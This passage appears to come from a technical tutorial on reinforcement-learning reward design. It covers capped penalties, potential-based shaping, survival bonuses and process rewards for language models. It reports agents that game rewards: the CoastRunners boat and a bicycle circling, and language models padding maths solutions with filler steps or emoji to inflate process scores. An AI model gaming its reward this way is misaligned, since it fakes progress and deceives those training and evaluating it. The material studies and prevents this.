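Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) faced the same trade-off in *MIMIC-MJX*, which trains simulated animals to copy recorded movements. They made each reward curve wide enough that an animal that paused briefly would not lose all its reward within a few frames, but narrow enough to favour accurate copying. They chose the widths by judgement, then tested how much the choice mattered. Changing the scales and weights of the reward terms tenfold in either direction made tracking only slightly worse. Those rewards combine many overlapping terms, which may make them less sensitive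 to such changes than a reward that depends on a single speed.

### Capping a penalty on speed

The best experimental evidence on capping a single term comes from a penalty. Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, trained seven simulated robots to reach a position and stay there. The reward at each step is

r = r₀ − β × (squared speed)

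The primary reward, r₀, depends only on positions and angles. The second term penalises movement, with weight β. In two of the tasks, the researchers also tried a cap that replaced the squared speed with min(squared speed, 4) and left r₀ unchanged.

One of these tasks uses a Pendubot, a two-link pendulum with a motor at only one joint. The robot has to swing both links upright and balance them. The primary reward is 1 when both links are upright and −11 when both hang straight down, a range of 12 per step. With β = 1, the capped penalty subtracts at most 4 per step. The uncapped penalty subtracts 100 when the squared speed is 100, and it has no upper limit.

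In the other task, a Franka robot arm with seven joints has to reach a given pose and hold it. The table shows how long each robot stayed in its target region without a break. The Pendubot is in its target region when both links are within about 9 degrees of upright and both joints are turning slower than 0.5 radians per second. A return target is the value the critic learns to predict, and the critic's error is the mean squared difference between its predictions and these targets.

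| Robot | Speed penalty | Time held | Average return target | Size of lowest return target | Critic's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendubot | None | 6.87 s | 31.9 | 910 | 320 |
| Pendubot | β = 1, no cap | 0.018 s | −928 | 3,010,000 | 26,500,000 |
| Pendubot | β = 1, capped at 4 | 5.72 s | −245 | 1,150 | 1,040 |
| Franka | None | 14.58 s | 94.5 | 69.1 | 0.495 |
| Franka | β = 1, no cap | 0.008 s | −819 | 1,910 | 1,090 |
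| Franka | β = 1, capped at 4 | 9.46 s | −99.2 | 187 | 149 |

The cap turned near-total failure into reasonable control for both robots, but each row of the table comes from a single training run. Zhang and colleagues also trained both robots with a range of weights and five random seeds each. In these sweeps, the cap made no difference at small weights, where training already worked, and restored much of the performance at large ones. The sweeps support the general effect, but the exact times and critic errors in the table could be quite different with another seed.

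### How rare high speeds spoil the critic

The critic's errors help explain the failure. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to a return of about 100. The capped Pendubot reward can't fall below −11 − 4 = −15 at any step, so the return can't fall below about −1,500. The lowest return targets averaged −1,150 with the cap, which is within that limit, and about −3 million without the cap.

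A few such values can dominate the critic's training. The critic minimises its squared error, so an error 1,000 times larger counts a million times more. In a training rollout of about 2.5 million steps, if the critic predicts an ordinary return for seven steps whose targets are −3 million, those seven steps produce the whole average squared error of 26.5 million. The network then changes mainly to fit them, and its estimates for ordinary situations get worse. Advantages are calculated from these estimates, so the policy learns from inaccurate advantages.

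Maps of the critic's estimates fit this account. Without the cap, the Pendubot estimates jumped between high and low values at neighbouring angles. With the cap, they rose smoothly towards the upright position. The uncapped Franka estimates were smoother but spread over a wide range of negative values, while the capped ones were highest near the target.

A large speed penalty can also train the robot to avoid moving, which lowers success even if the critic is accurate. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the critic's errors, and a cap reduces both.

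The position of the cap probably helped too. The cap took effect at a squared speed of 4, which is 2 radians per second if only one joint is moving. To count as balanced, each Pendubot joint had to turn slower than 0.5 radians per second, which puts the sum of squares below 0.5. The cap therefore affected only much faster movements, and a robot settling into its final position could still reduce its penalty by slowing down.

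### Leaving the term out

In both tasks the robots did better still with no speed penalty. The Pendubot held its balance for 6.87 s instead of 5.72 s, and the Franka held its pose for 14.58 s instead of 9.46 s. The five-seed averages without the penalty were similar, at 7.00 s and 14.86 s. All seven robots learned their tasks without the penalty, but two of them never succeeded when it had its heaviest weight.

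A robot that rushes past its target has to learn to brake. Overshooting already reduces its reward, because it spends less time at the target. In any given situation, r₀ is the same whatever the robot does next, so it cancels out of the advantage, which depends only on where the action leads. A critic that takes the robot's speed as input can predict that a fast approach will end in an overshoot, so braking gets a positive advantage.

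The speed still has to be among the policy's inputs. Removing it cut the Pendubot's average time in balance from 7.00 s to less than 0.001 s.

Designers may include speed penalties out of habit from classical control, where they serve another purpose. Zhang and colleagues also planned Pendubot movements with a conventional optimiser, which computes a whole movement from known equations of motion. Without a speed penalty, the optimiser found almost no plan that kept the pendulum balanced, because too many solutions scored equally well for it to settle on one. A weight of around 2 worked best, giving 3.8 s of balance, and much larger weights failed again. A reinforcement learning agent doesn't use that optimiser and may not need the penalty.

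A speed penalty did help when the primary reward didn't specify the posture of the whole arm. The Franka arm has one more joint than it needs to place its hand, so it can keep moving while the hand stays still. When the reward specified only the hand's position and orientation, the arm reached its target and then kept drifting. It stayed within the joint speed limit only 8.8% of the time, compared with 75.9% when the reward specified the whole arm's posture. Adding a speed penalty with β = 0.001 to the hand-only reward raised the rate from 8.8% to 77.5%, and the arm held its pose for 15.13 s on average over five seeds.

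With that weight, a squared speed of 4 reduces the reward by only 0.004 per step. The penalty was effective because drifting and stopping otherwise earned the arm the same reward, so even a very small penalty favoured stopping. Before capping a troublesome term, a designer should therefore try training without it, and then with a weight just large enough to break ties. These results come from simulated tasks in which the goal is to come to rest, so they don't show that speed terms are unnecessary for a kick or a throw, which needs speed at the right moment.

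### What the agent can't learn beyond a cap

The term is constant beyond a hard cap, so it gives no information about which behaviour is better there. This is deliberate for a bonus, but it causes trouble if the agent starts training in that flat region. On the harder shot, every attempt at 10 m/s or more misses. An agent that begins at 15 m/s earns the capped bonus of 0.6 and no primary reward, and slightly slower shots earn the same. It has to try a shot below 10 m/s by chance before it can learn anything. Letting the bonus decline gently above 6 m/s would give the agent a reason to slow down, and a floor on the decline would keep the bonus's range modest.

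A capped penalty has a worse side effect, because any excess beyond the cap adds no further penalty. Suppose a joint has to turn through 12 radians, and each second of movement incurs a penalty equal to the joint's squared speed.

| Speed | Duration | Cost without a cap | Cost with a cap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rad/s | 12 s | 12 | 12 |
| 2 rad/s | 6 s | 24 | 24 |
| 6 rad/s | 2 s | 72 | 8 |
| 12 rad/s | 1 s | 144 | 4 |

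Without a cap, the total penalty always rises with speed. With the cap, it is highest in the table at 2 rad/s and lowest at 12 rad/s, because at 12 rad/s the robot receives the maximum penalty for only a second. The designer meant to discourage violent movement, but the capped term penalizes it least. The same could happen with the energy penalty in *MIMIC-MJX*, min(power, E_max), although an animal that moves much faster than the recording also loses imitation reward.

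One way to avoid this is to set the cap well above any speed the task needs, so that it only removes extreme values. Another is to let the penalty keep growing, but more slowly. A Huber penalty is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. On its linear part, doubling the speed doubles the penalty per second and halves the duration, so the robot gains almost nothing by rushing. Zhang and colleagues use a smooth version of this curve for posture errors in their humanoid task. However, the curve has no maximum, so it bounds B only if the errors themselves have a limit.

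If small amounts of movement are harmless, the designer can make the penalty flat for small values instead of large ones. *Light-Loco-Parkour* does not penalize its humanoid for foot accelerations up to 30 m/s², and the penalty grows with the excess above that. This discourages hard landings without affecting ordinary steps, but the penalty again has no upper limit. A penalty of min(max(x − a, 0), b) is zero for values of x up to a and never exceeds b.

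Floors on rewards also create flat regions. The reward for the muscular table tennis robot stops falling at −0.2, for example, and some code for legged robots floors the total reward at zero.

### Capping terms that depend on noisy sensors

Designers also cap terms because the measurements behind them may be wrong. Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, trained a small humanoid to dribble a ball into a goal using only its own camera and motion sensors. The robot often loses sight of the ball, and its estimate of the ball's position can jump when the ball reappears. If the robot is rewarded for every reduction in its estimated distance to the ball, an error that shortens the estimate by a metre brings the same reward as a metre of real progress.

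To limit the damage, the researchers clipped the reward terms for approaching the ball and facing it. They gave these rewards, and the reward for moving the ball towards the goal, only when the robot had tracked the ball throughout the step. They also capped the penalty for losing track of the ball, which rises for half a second and then stays at 0.5 per step, however long the gap lasts.

After training, the robot scored all five goals in its test within ten minutes. A version without memory had scored none during training. This comparison shows the effect of memory, not clipping, because the researchers didn't train a version without clipping. A cap doesn't correct errors smaller than its limit or errors in other reward terms. The bonus of 10 for a goal depends on the estimated ball position, so the robot can receive it for a goal that never happened. The researchers therefore counted real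 goals separately.

A cap that is too tight can remove the useful part of a noisy signal. Suppose the robot gets 4 cm closer to the ball at each step, but the measurement is equally likely to be 10 cm too high or 10 cm too low. The measured progress is then +14 cm or −6 cm, which averages to the correct 4 cm. If the designer clips the term at 5 cm in both directions, the values become +5 cm and −5 cm, and the robot's average reward for its progress is zero. The limit should be wider than the ordinary noise but narrow enough to catch the rare large jumps.

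### One term or the whole reward

In the speed-penalty experiments, the cap applied only to the squared speed. Clipping the whole Pendubot reward from below at −4 would also have removed the extreme values, but it would have erased differences in the primary reward. A motionless Pendubot receives −11 when hanging straight down and −5 when both links are horizontal. After clipping, it would receive −4 in both positions, so raising the links from hanging to horizontal would not increase its reward. Capping the auxiliary term before adding it to the rest preserves the difference between the two positions.

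The best-known case of clipping a whole reward is DQN, the Atari agent from the first section. Its rewards were clipped so that every gain counted as 1 and every loss as −1. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost between 200 and 1,600, but after clipping both gave the agent the same reward. Pellets are safer and more plentiful, so the agent had little reason to chase ghosts.

PopArt, the method introduced in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, keeps the original rewards and rescales the critic's targets instead. During training it tracks the average μ and the spread s of the returns, and the critic learns to predict

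(return − μ) / s

These targets have a similar size in every game. To recover an actual return, the agent multiplies the critic's output by s and adds μ. Both μ and s change as the agent improves, which would distort what the critic has already learned. PopArt corrects for this by adjusting the last layer of the network whenever they change. If s grows from 10 to 100 while μ stays at 0, the adjustment changes an output of 5 to 0.5, and both represent a return of 50.

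With this method, a ghost is again worth many pellets. But scores did not improve in every game, perhaps because frequent rewards of equal size can be easier to learn from.

Later methods also dealt with the scale of returns without making large and small rewards equal. *Return-based Scaling* divides the critic's errors by an estimate of how widely returns vary. R2D2, an Atari agent from 2019, compresses the critic's targets with a curve based on the square root:

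h(x) = sign(x) × (√(|x| + 1) − 1) + εx

where ε is a small constant. Ignoring the last part, a return of 1 becomes 0.41 and a return of 1,000 becomes 30.6. DreamerV3, a 2023 agent that learns a model of its environment, uses a logarithm in a similar way, which turns the same two returns into 0.69 and 6.9. In both cases the larger return remains larger.

These methods solve the problem of scale but do not stop an auxiliary term from outweighing the main task reward. The parcel robot from the first section earns 200 for dropping a parcel at high speed and 12 for delivering it. Dropping the parcel still has the higher return after rescaling or compression, so a designer who replaces clipping with one of these methods still needs to cap the speed bonus.

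### Bounded rewards for language models

Sometimes the primary reward needs a cap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices how to score answers. The language model then trains to raise that score. The score has no fixed maximum and only approximates what people want, so a very high score may reflect a flaw in the reward model rather than an excellent answer.

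*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes passing the score through a sigmoid, after subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt:

reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score − reference score)))

The result lies between 0 and 1. Reward models of this kind use the same formula to estimate the probability that people would prefer one answer to another, so the reward is the estimated probability that they would prefer the new answer to the reference.

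An answer that ties with the reference gets a reward of 0.5, one that scores 4 points higher gets 0.98, and one that scores 8 points higher gets 0.9997. The language model therefore gains little by pushing the score to extremes. The reward rises fastest where the two scores are equal, which suits the start of training if the model's answers are then about as good as the references.

The curve is also flat at the bottom, so an answer that scores 8 points below the reference gets almost no reward, and so does a slightly better one. The method averages the reward over several reference answers for stability. If their scores differ, averaging also spreads the steep part of the curve over a wider range, so fewer answers fall where the reward is nearly flat.

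## Auxiliary terms that are paid at every step

A cap on each step still lets the total grow over an episode. If a term adds at most b per step, that total can reach

b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.99 this is 100 times the cap, and with 0.999 it is 1,000 times.

### When it pays never to finish

Suppose an agent can finish its task whenever it likes. Finishing earns 1 and ends the episode, and every step before that earns b. If the agent takes k extra steps first, its return is

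b(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) + γᵏ

The first part is the bonus it collects while waiting, and the second is the discounted reward for success. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

| Bonus per step (b) | Finish at once | Finish after 100 steps | Never finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 1.63 | 2 |

At b = 0.01, the bonus gained by waiting exactly offsets what success loses through discounting, so finishing now, finishing later and never finishing all give the same return. Any larger bonus makes never finishing the best policy, even a bonus of 0.02, which is only a fiftieth of the reward for success.

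A time limit reduces the total but does not change this threshold. When b is above 0.01, the agent does best by finishing on the last permitted step, if it can time this. Designers often raise the discount factor so that a late success counts for more, but raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 also lowers the break-even bonus from 0.01 to 0.001.

The threshold is also lower if the agent has to give up the bonus to pursue success. If success takes 100 steps without the bonus, its discounted value at the start is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so a bonus above 0.0037 per step is enough to keep the agent from trying.

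One remedy is to cap the auxiliary term's total over an episode. The code keeps a running sum and stops adding the term to the reward when the sum reaches a limit, which bounds B directly. The policy and the critic need the running sum as an input, because otherwise the bonus appears to stop at random. For an event such as touching a ball, the designer can reward only the first touch.

### Agents that went round in circles

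Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The agent circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward on the half of each circle that headed towards the goal and receiving no penalty on the other half.

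Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal with a reward of 100. Every move between positions gives a reward of −1, and each move toward the goal adds a bonus of 3. One move forward and one back therefore give −1 + 3 − 1 = +1. Without discounting, the agent can repeat these two moves until its total reward exceeds any fixed goal reward.

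A bonus for touching the ball can distract a soccer agent in the same way. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes an agent that "vibrates" against the ball, touching it continually, and never tries to score. Each touch earns little, but the number of touches is unlimited.

Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, show one way to reward contact with the ball safely. They evolved programs for a simulated soccer team, selecting teams by a score for each whole game. Kicking could change this score by at most a hundredth of a point per game, while each goal was worth a full point. Because the limit covered all the kicks in a game together, extra kicks could not add up to the value of a goal.

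OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course or finishing. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in an isolated lagoon, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

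DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward (an extra reward for steps towards a goal) that changed the best policy. A cap on the points from targets would have ended the gain from circling, but it would not have rewarded the boat for crossing the finishing line. The designers would also have had to add a primary reward for that.

### Potential-based shaping

The bicycle could profit from a circle because the reward counted progress and ignored its loss. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to reward progress without that side effect. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, the auxiliary term is

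F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. The same happens in an episode of any length, leaving only the terms for the first and last states. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). In an episode that never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to zero if the potential is bounded, so the total is again −Φ(s₀).

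The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so it can't change that total. The auxiliary range B in the earlier bound is therefore zero for any given start, and the agent has no reason to give up any primary return.

In Klassen's example, we can give the four positions potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, and the goal a potential of 0. A move forward now earns −1 + 3 and a move back earns −1 − 3, so the two moves together earn −2, the same as without the bonus. Every route from the first position to the goal earns 9 more than before, so the direct route, which now earns 106 instead of 97, is still the best.

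Shaping also lowers the expected return of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the order of the actions doesn't change. Klassen points out that this shift is the same under any policy, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original one.

### What shaping is good for

If shaping changes neither the best policy nor the advantages, it can help only by making learning faster. Suppose the potential of each state were the best return obtainable from it. Then, on average, the best action would earn an immediate reward of 0 and every other action would earn less. The agent could learn which action was best without waiting for the end of the episode.

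A designer can't know those values in advance but can often guess at them. Ng and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where each move earns a reward of −1 and has an 80% chance of going in the intended direction. They assumed an attempted move towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress, and set the potential to minus the distance divided by 0.8. A position 8 squares from the goal thus has a potential of −10. The agent learned faster with this potential, and also with one half as large.

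In a second test, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential rose with the number of flags collected. This is safer than rewarding each visit to a checkpoint, because returning to an old flag doesn't change the potential. A potential based on how much of the course the boat had completed would likewise have given it nothing to gain by staying in the lagoon.

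A bad potential can still slow learning by sending the agent to explore the wrong places. Parr notes that the damage is limited because the best policy remains the same.

For the same reason, potential-based shaping can't encode a lasting preference. If the ball-striking designer wants firmer shots and accepts a few misses in return, the best policy has to change, and potential-based shaping leaves it unchanged. Potentials suit terms that guide the agent towards success, but terms for speed, brevity or gentle movement need a nonzero B, which the designer has to limit by other means.

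Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping term that is not potential-based changes the best policy in some task, though it may leave it unchanged in others. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task. The guarantee for potentials is valuable because it holds without any knowledge of how the environment behaves.

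### Conditions that are easy to break

The potential has to be zero at every true end of an episode, including failures. Suppose Φ counts the metres a robot has covered from its start. The robot can end the episode by delivering a parcel at 2 m, for a reward of 1, or by falling into a pit at 10 m, for a reward of 0. If the code keeps those potentials at the end, the undiscounted total is 1 + 2 = 3 for the delivery and 10 for the fall. With the potential set to zero at both endings, shaping adds nothing to either total, so the delivery gets 1 and the fall gets 0.

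Correct shaping code can appear to reward crashing. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, a robot that crashes 8 m from the goal receives +8 on the final step, and a designer who sees this in the logs may remove it. But a robot that started 10 m away receives a total of 10 from shaping whether it crashes there (2 for the approach and 8 on the final step) or reaches the goal.

If a time limit is part of the task, reaching it is like any other end of an episode. If the limit exists only to keep training episodes short, many programs add the critic's estimate of the return that would have followed. The potential should keep its usual value in that case, because the critic's estimate already has it subtracted.

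The shaping term must use the same γ as training. Parr notes that people sometimes leave it out and reward the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). With γ = 0.99, an agent that moves back and forth between states with potentials of 0 and 3 then gains 3 on the way up and loses only 2.97, after discounting, on the way down. Repeating this forever earns a discounted total of about 1.5, which is more than a success worth 1. If γ is 1, the plain difference is correct, but the proof then requires that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state.

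The potential must depend on the state and not on the policy. If the agent could change the potential of its starting state by behaving differently, −Φ(s₀) would no longer be the same for every policy. But the potential may change with time. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, the 1999 result covered only fixed potentials, and Devlin and Kudenko extended it to time-varying ones in 2012. When the agent leaves a state, the code then has to subtract the same value it added on arrival, even if the potential has changed since.

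For the same reason, clipping a shaping term can destroy its guarantee. Suppose the potential rises by 1 in each of three small steps and falls by 3 in one large step back. The changes cancel, apart from discounting. If each change is clipped to between −1 and +1, the agent gains 3 − 1 = 2 on every loop. The bicycle's reward was an extreme case, equivalent to replacing every negative change with zero. A designer can avoid this by capping the potential instead. For example, changes in −min(distance, 10) still cancel around any loop, though they give no guidance beyond 10 m.

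Rescaling can do similar damage, since the terms stop cancelling when group normalisation changes some of them by different amounts from others.

### Scoring every step of a mathematical argument

Language models can collect bonuses repeatedly too. A process reward model scores each reasoning step in a solution for correctness. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) write the usual objective for such rewards as the sum of all step scores. A language model can therefore increase its total reward by writing more steps, even if no single score can exceed 1.

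Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used PPO to train a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. They rewarded correct final answers and added process scores for each step. The model learned to exploit the process scores by writing many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, and eventually steps of a single word or an emoji.

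In one example, a question about the tenth term of a sequence, the return reached 146.42. The useful-looking steps at the start scored over 0.9 each. The filler steps near the end scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but there were many of them. A correct answer had a weight of 5 in the experiments, so about 40 steps at 0.13 each added more to the return than a correct answer did.

Gao and colleagues tested two familiar remedies for length by adding nonsense steps, repeated steps and repeated last sentences to existing solutions and calculating the returns. With a fixed penalty per step, some padded solutions still had higher returns than the originals, as one would expect if the penalty is smaller than the filler's score. Dividing the reward by the number of steps also failed when the last sentence was repeated often enough.

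They proposed two other changes. The first, Clip, replaces each score with

min(score − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. With η = 0.8, for example, scores of 0.98, 0.93 and 0.20 become 0, 0 and −0.6. No step can earn more than zero, so padding never helps, and a poor step costs something. The total has no fixed lower limit, however, because each further poor step can subtract up to η. An answer with few steps has fewer chances to lose reward.

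The second change, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step receives zero because the reward for a correct answer already covers it. If a solution has four steps and the first three score 0.98, 0.93 and 0.20, their rewards are 0.05, 0.73 and 0.20. The rewards from any of these steps onward add up to that step's score: 0.98 from the first, 0.93 from the second and 0.20 from the third.

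Training credits each step with the total reward from that step on. With Delta, this total is the step's own score plus the reward for a correct answer, however many steps follow. The process scores can add at most 1 to the total, while a correct answer adds 5.

Delta limits how much the scores can add, but within that limit it can still change which answer earns the most. Potential-based shaping, which Delta resembles with the sign reversed, is guaranteed not to do this. Its total depends on a starting state that the agent can't change, whereas Delta's total depends on the score of the first step, which the model writes.

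The table shows accuracy on the MATH test set. For greedy accuracy, the model always chooses the most probable next token, and for sampled accuracy, it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With process scores | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| With Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
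| With Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The row for plain process scores gives the result after the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy fell further afterwards. A version with standardised scores reached 29.66% after two passes and fell to 12.36% by the fifth.

Both changes prevented the collapse, but neither improved much on rewarding the correct answer alone. The combination gained 0.86 points in greedy accuracy. On five other models, it ranged from 0.68 points better to 0.42 points worse. For a designer who can check the final answer, the process scores in this experiment added a serious risk and little accuracy.

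### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) changed the return itself, valuing a solution by its worst step, so ten good steps earn no more than one. Every step up to and including the worst receives the lowest score as its return, and every later step receives zero. The return therefore always stays within the range of a single score.

The table shows both methods applied to a wrong solution from their training runs. Scores here can be negative. The model spent its first three steps on planning.

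| Step | Score | Return with a sum | Return with a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

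With the sum, training raises the probability of the planning steps and lowers that of every solving step, including correct ones. The model learned to plan at length and never solve anything. With the minimum, no step of this wrong solution gains. In practice the researchers used a smoother version, which multiplies each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores:

weight of step i = exp(−scoreᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−scoreⱼ/T)

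As T approaches zero, all the weight shifts to the worst step and the returns approach those in the last column. The training runs used T = 0.1.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the sum collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score over five mathematics tests was about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. Training with the minimum, using process scores alone, gave an average of 49.3, about the same as the 48.3 from rewarding correct answers. It also reached the same accuracy on one test in about 30% as many training steps.

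The best average, 53.3, came from combining process scores with a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems. Most of its lead over the reward for correct answers alone comes from one contest, AMC23, where the combination scored 82.5% compared with 60%. On the other four tests, the combination averaged about 46 and the reward for correct answers alone about 45, so the evidence that the combination improves stability is stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

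Because an extra step can raise a sum of scores but never their minimum, the new method removed the incentive to pad, though it still left one to write very little. With process scores alone, training eventually failed in every experiment, in one case at step 270. The model gave empty answers or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The process reward model reads from left to right, so its high scores for these openings did not account for the fact that nothing followed. Rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this, because an empty answer is never correct.

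Another failure Cheng and colleagues saw was answers with a single enormous step, which they traced to how they calculated advantages. They had subtracted the average step score of the other answers once for every step. If that average is 0.1, an answer with five steps loses 0.5 and an answer with one step loses 0.1, even when their totals are equal. Subtracting an average per token instead removed the preference for fewer steps.

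Rewarding correct answers did not protect training from a fault in the checker. In a run with doubled process scores, the checker began to accept long, highly repetitive answers as correct at step 361, and training collapsed by step 365. Giving those answers zero reward didn't help much, because the model produced other forms of repetition that the detector missed.

### Exploration bonuses

Designers also reward agents at every step for reaching unfamiliar situations. A simple version adds a bonus of w/√n, where n is the number of earlier visits to the situation and w is a weight. With w = 0.1, the bonus is 0.01 per step after 100 visits, which is the break-even value from the start of this section if γ = 0.99 and success is worth 1. After 10,000 visits it is 0.001, and receiving that bonus forever would give a discounted total of only 0.1. The bonus may outweigh the task reward early in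 training, but its influence fades as the agent runs out of unfamiliar situations.

Some bonuses never run out. If the agent gets reward whenever it fails to predict what it will see next, it can collect reward indefinitely by watching a screen of random noise. Capping the bonus at b per step still allows a discounted total of b/(1 − γ).

Badia and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, wanted a bonus that would last, so that their Atari agent would keep exploring throughout training. They multiply two measures of novelty:

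bonus = novelty within this episode × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The first measure resets every episode. The multiplier α measures how unfamiliar a situation is relative to everything the agent has seen in training. The cap at 5 stops one very strange observation from producing an enormous bonus, and the floor at 1 keeps the bonus from vanishing once the whole game has become familiar.

These limits apply only to the multiplier, so they do not bound the total bonus over an episode. Badia and colleagues address this by training a family of policies, each with a different weight on the bonus. One policy has a weight of zero, so it maximises only the game's own reward, but it also learns from the experience that the exploring policies collect.

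## Constant offsets, survival bonuses and time costs

Some auxiliary terms add the same amount to the reward at every step, whatever the agent does. Such a constant offset does not favour any action within a step. It can still affect behaviour, because the agent receives it only while the episode lasts, and in many tasks the agent's actions determine how long that is.

If the designer adds c to every reward in an episode of T steps, the return changes by

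c + γc + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

or simply cT without discounting. The agent can influence only one quantity in this formula, T. If every episode lasts 200 steps, the return of every policy changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. If the agent can end the episode early, a positive c rewards it for carrying on and a negative c rewards it for stopping.

### One task with three offsets

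Suppose a robot can reach a goal in 30 steps and earn 10, crash at step 2 and lose 10, or stand idle until the episode ends at step 200. The last three columns show its return without discounting.

| Outcome | Steps | Final reward | −1 per step | 0 per step | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 30 | 10 | −20 | 10 | 40 |
| Crashes | 2 | −10 | −12 | −10 | −8 |
| Idles | 200 | 0 | −200 | 0 | 200 |

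The robot gets the highest return by crashing if each step carries a penalty of 1, by reaching the goal if there is no offset, and by standing idle if each step earns a bonus of 1.

Reaching the goal beats crashing if 10 + 30c > −10 + 2c, so c must be above about −0.71. It beats idling if 10 + 30c > 200c, so c must be below about 0.06. This task therefore leaves much more room for a time cost than for a bonus. With a discount factor of 0.99, the upper limit rises to about 0.12, because most of the idle robot's bonus comes late.

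The safe range is narrower early in training, when the robot has not yet found the goal and can only crash or idle. Crashing then earns more than idling whenever c is below about −0.05. With c = −0.1, for example, a crash earns −10.2 and idling earns −20. The robot may learn to crash first, and it then has little chance of discovering the goal because its episodes last only two steps.

### Survival bonuses

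Designers of walking robots often add a positive offset, called a survival, alive or healthy bonus, to the reward. An untrained robot moves so jerkily that its penalties can exceed its reward for walking. Since a fall usually ends the episode, a robot without the bonus may do best by falling at once.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) demonstrates the problem with a pendulum that has to balance upright. If each step has a cost and the episode ends when the pendulum tilts too far, tipping it over becomes a second solution because it avoids all further costs. The paper suggests adding a penalty for ending early or a bonus for every step before the end. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) likewise says that its survival reward keeps the robot from learning to end episodes early at the beginning of training.

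In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026), a simulated rat's reward includes a bonus for staying up, with a weight of 0.2, and two terms for matching a target speed, with a combined weight of 0.8. According to the paper, the bonus discourages early termination "without shaping behavior". The bonus doesn't affect the comparison between two gaits that both last the whole episode. But a gait that matches the speed more closely and falls sooner loses the bonus for the remaining timesteps, so the bonus also makes the rat more cautious.

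A survival bonus may lead a robot to learn to stand still instead of moving. Asai, Noda and Morimoto (2025), in *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions*, trained a one-legged robot with a bonus of 1 per step for staying up and at most 1 more for moving at 1 m/s. A robot that stands still for the full 20 seconds therefore earns about half the maximum. Without discounting, standing still would earn more than hopping at the target speed and falling before the tenth second.

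Discounting makes hopping much more attractive in this task. Asai and colleagues used a discount factor that reduces the value of rewards by about 40% each second. At that rate, a robot that hops at the target speed and falls after about 1.3 seconds gets the same discounted return as one that stands for 20 seconds. With ten decisions per second and full sensor information, the trained robots averaged 91–95% of the maximum return, so they were clearly moving.

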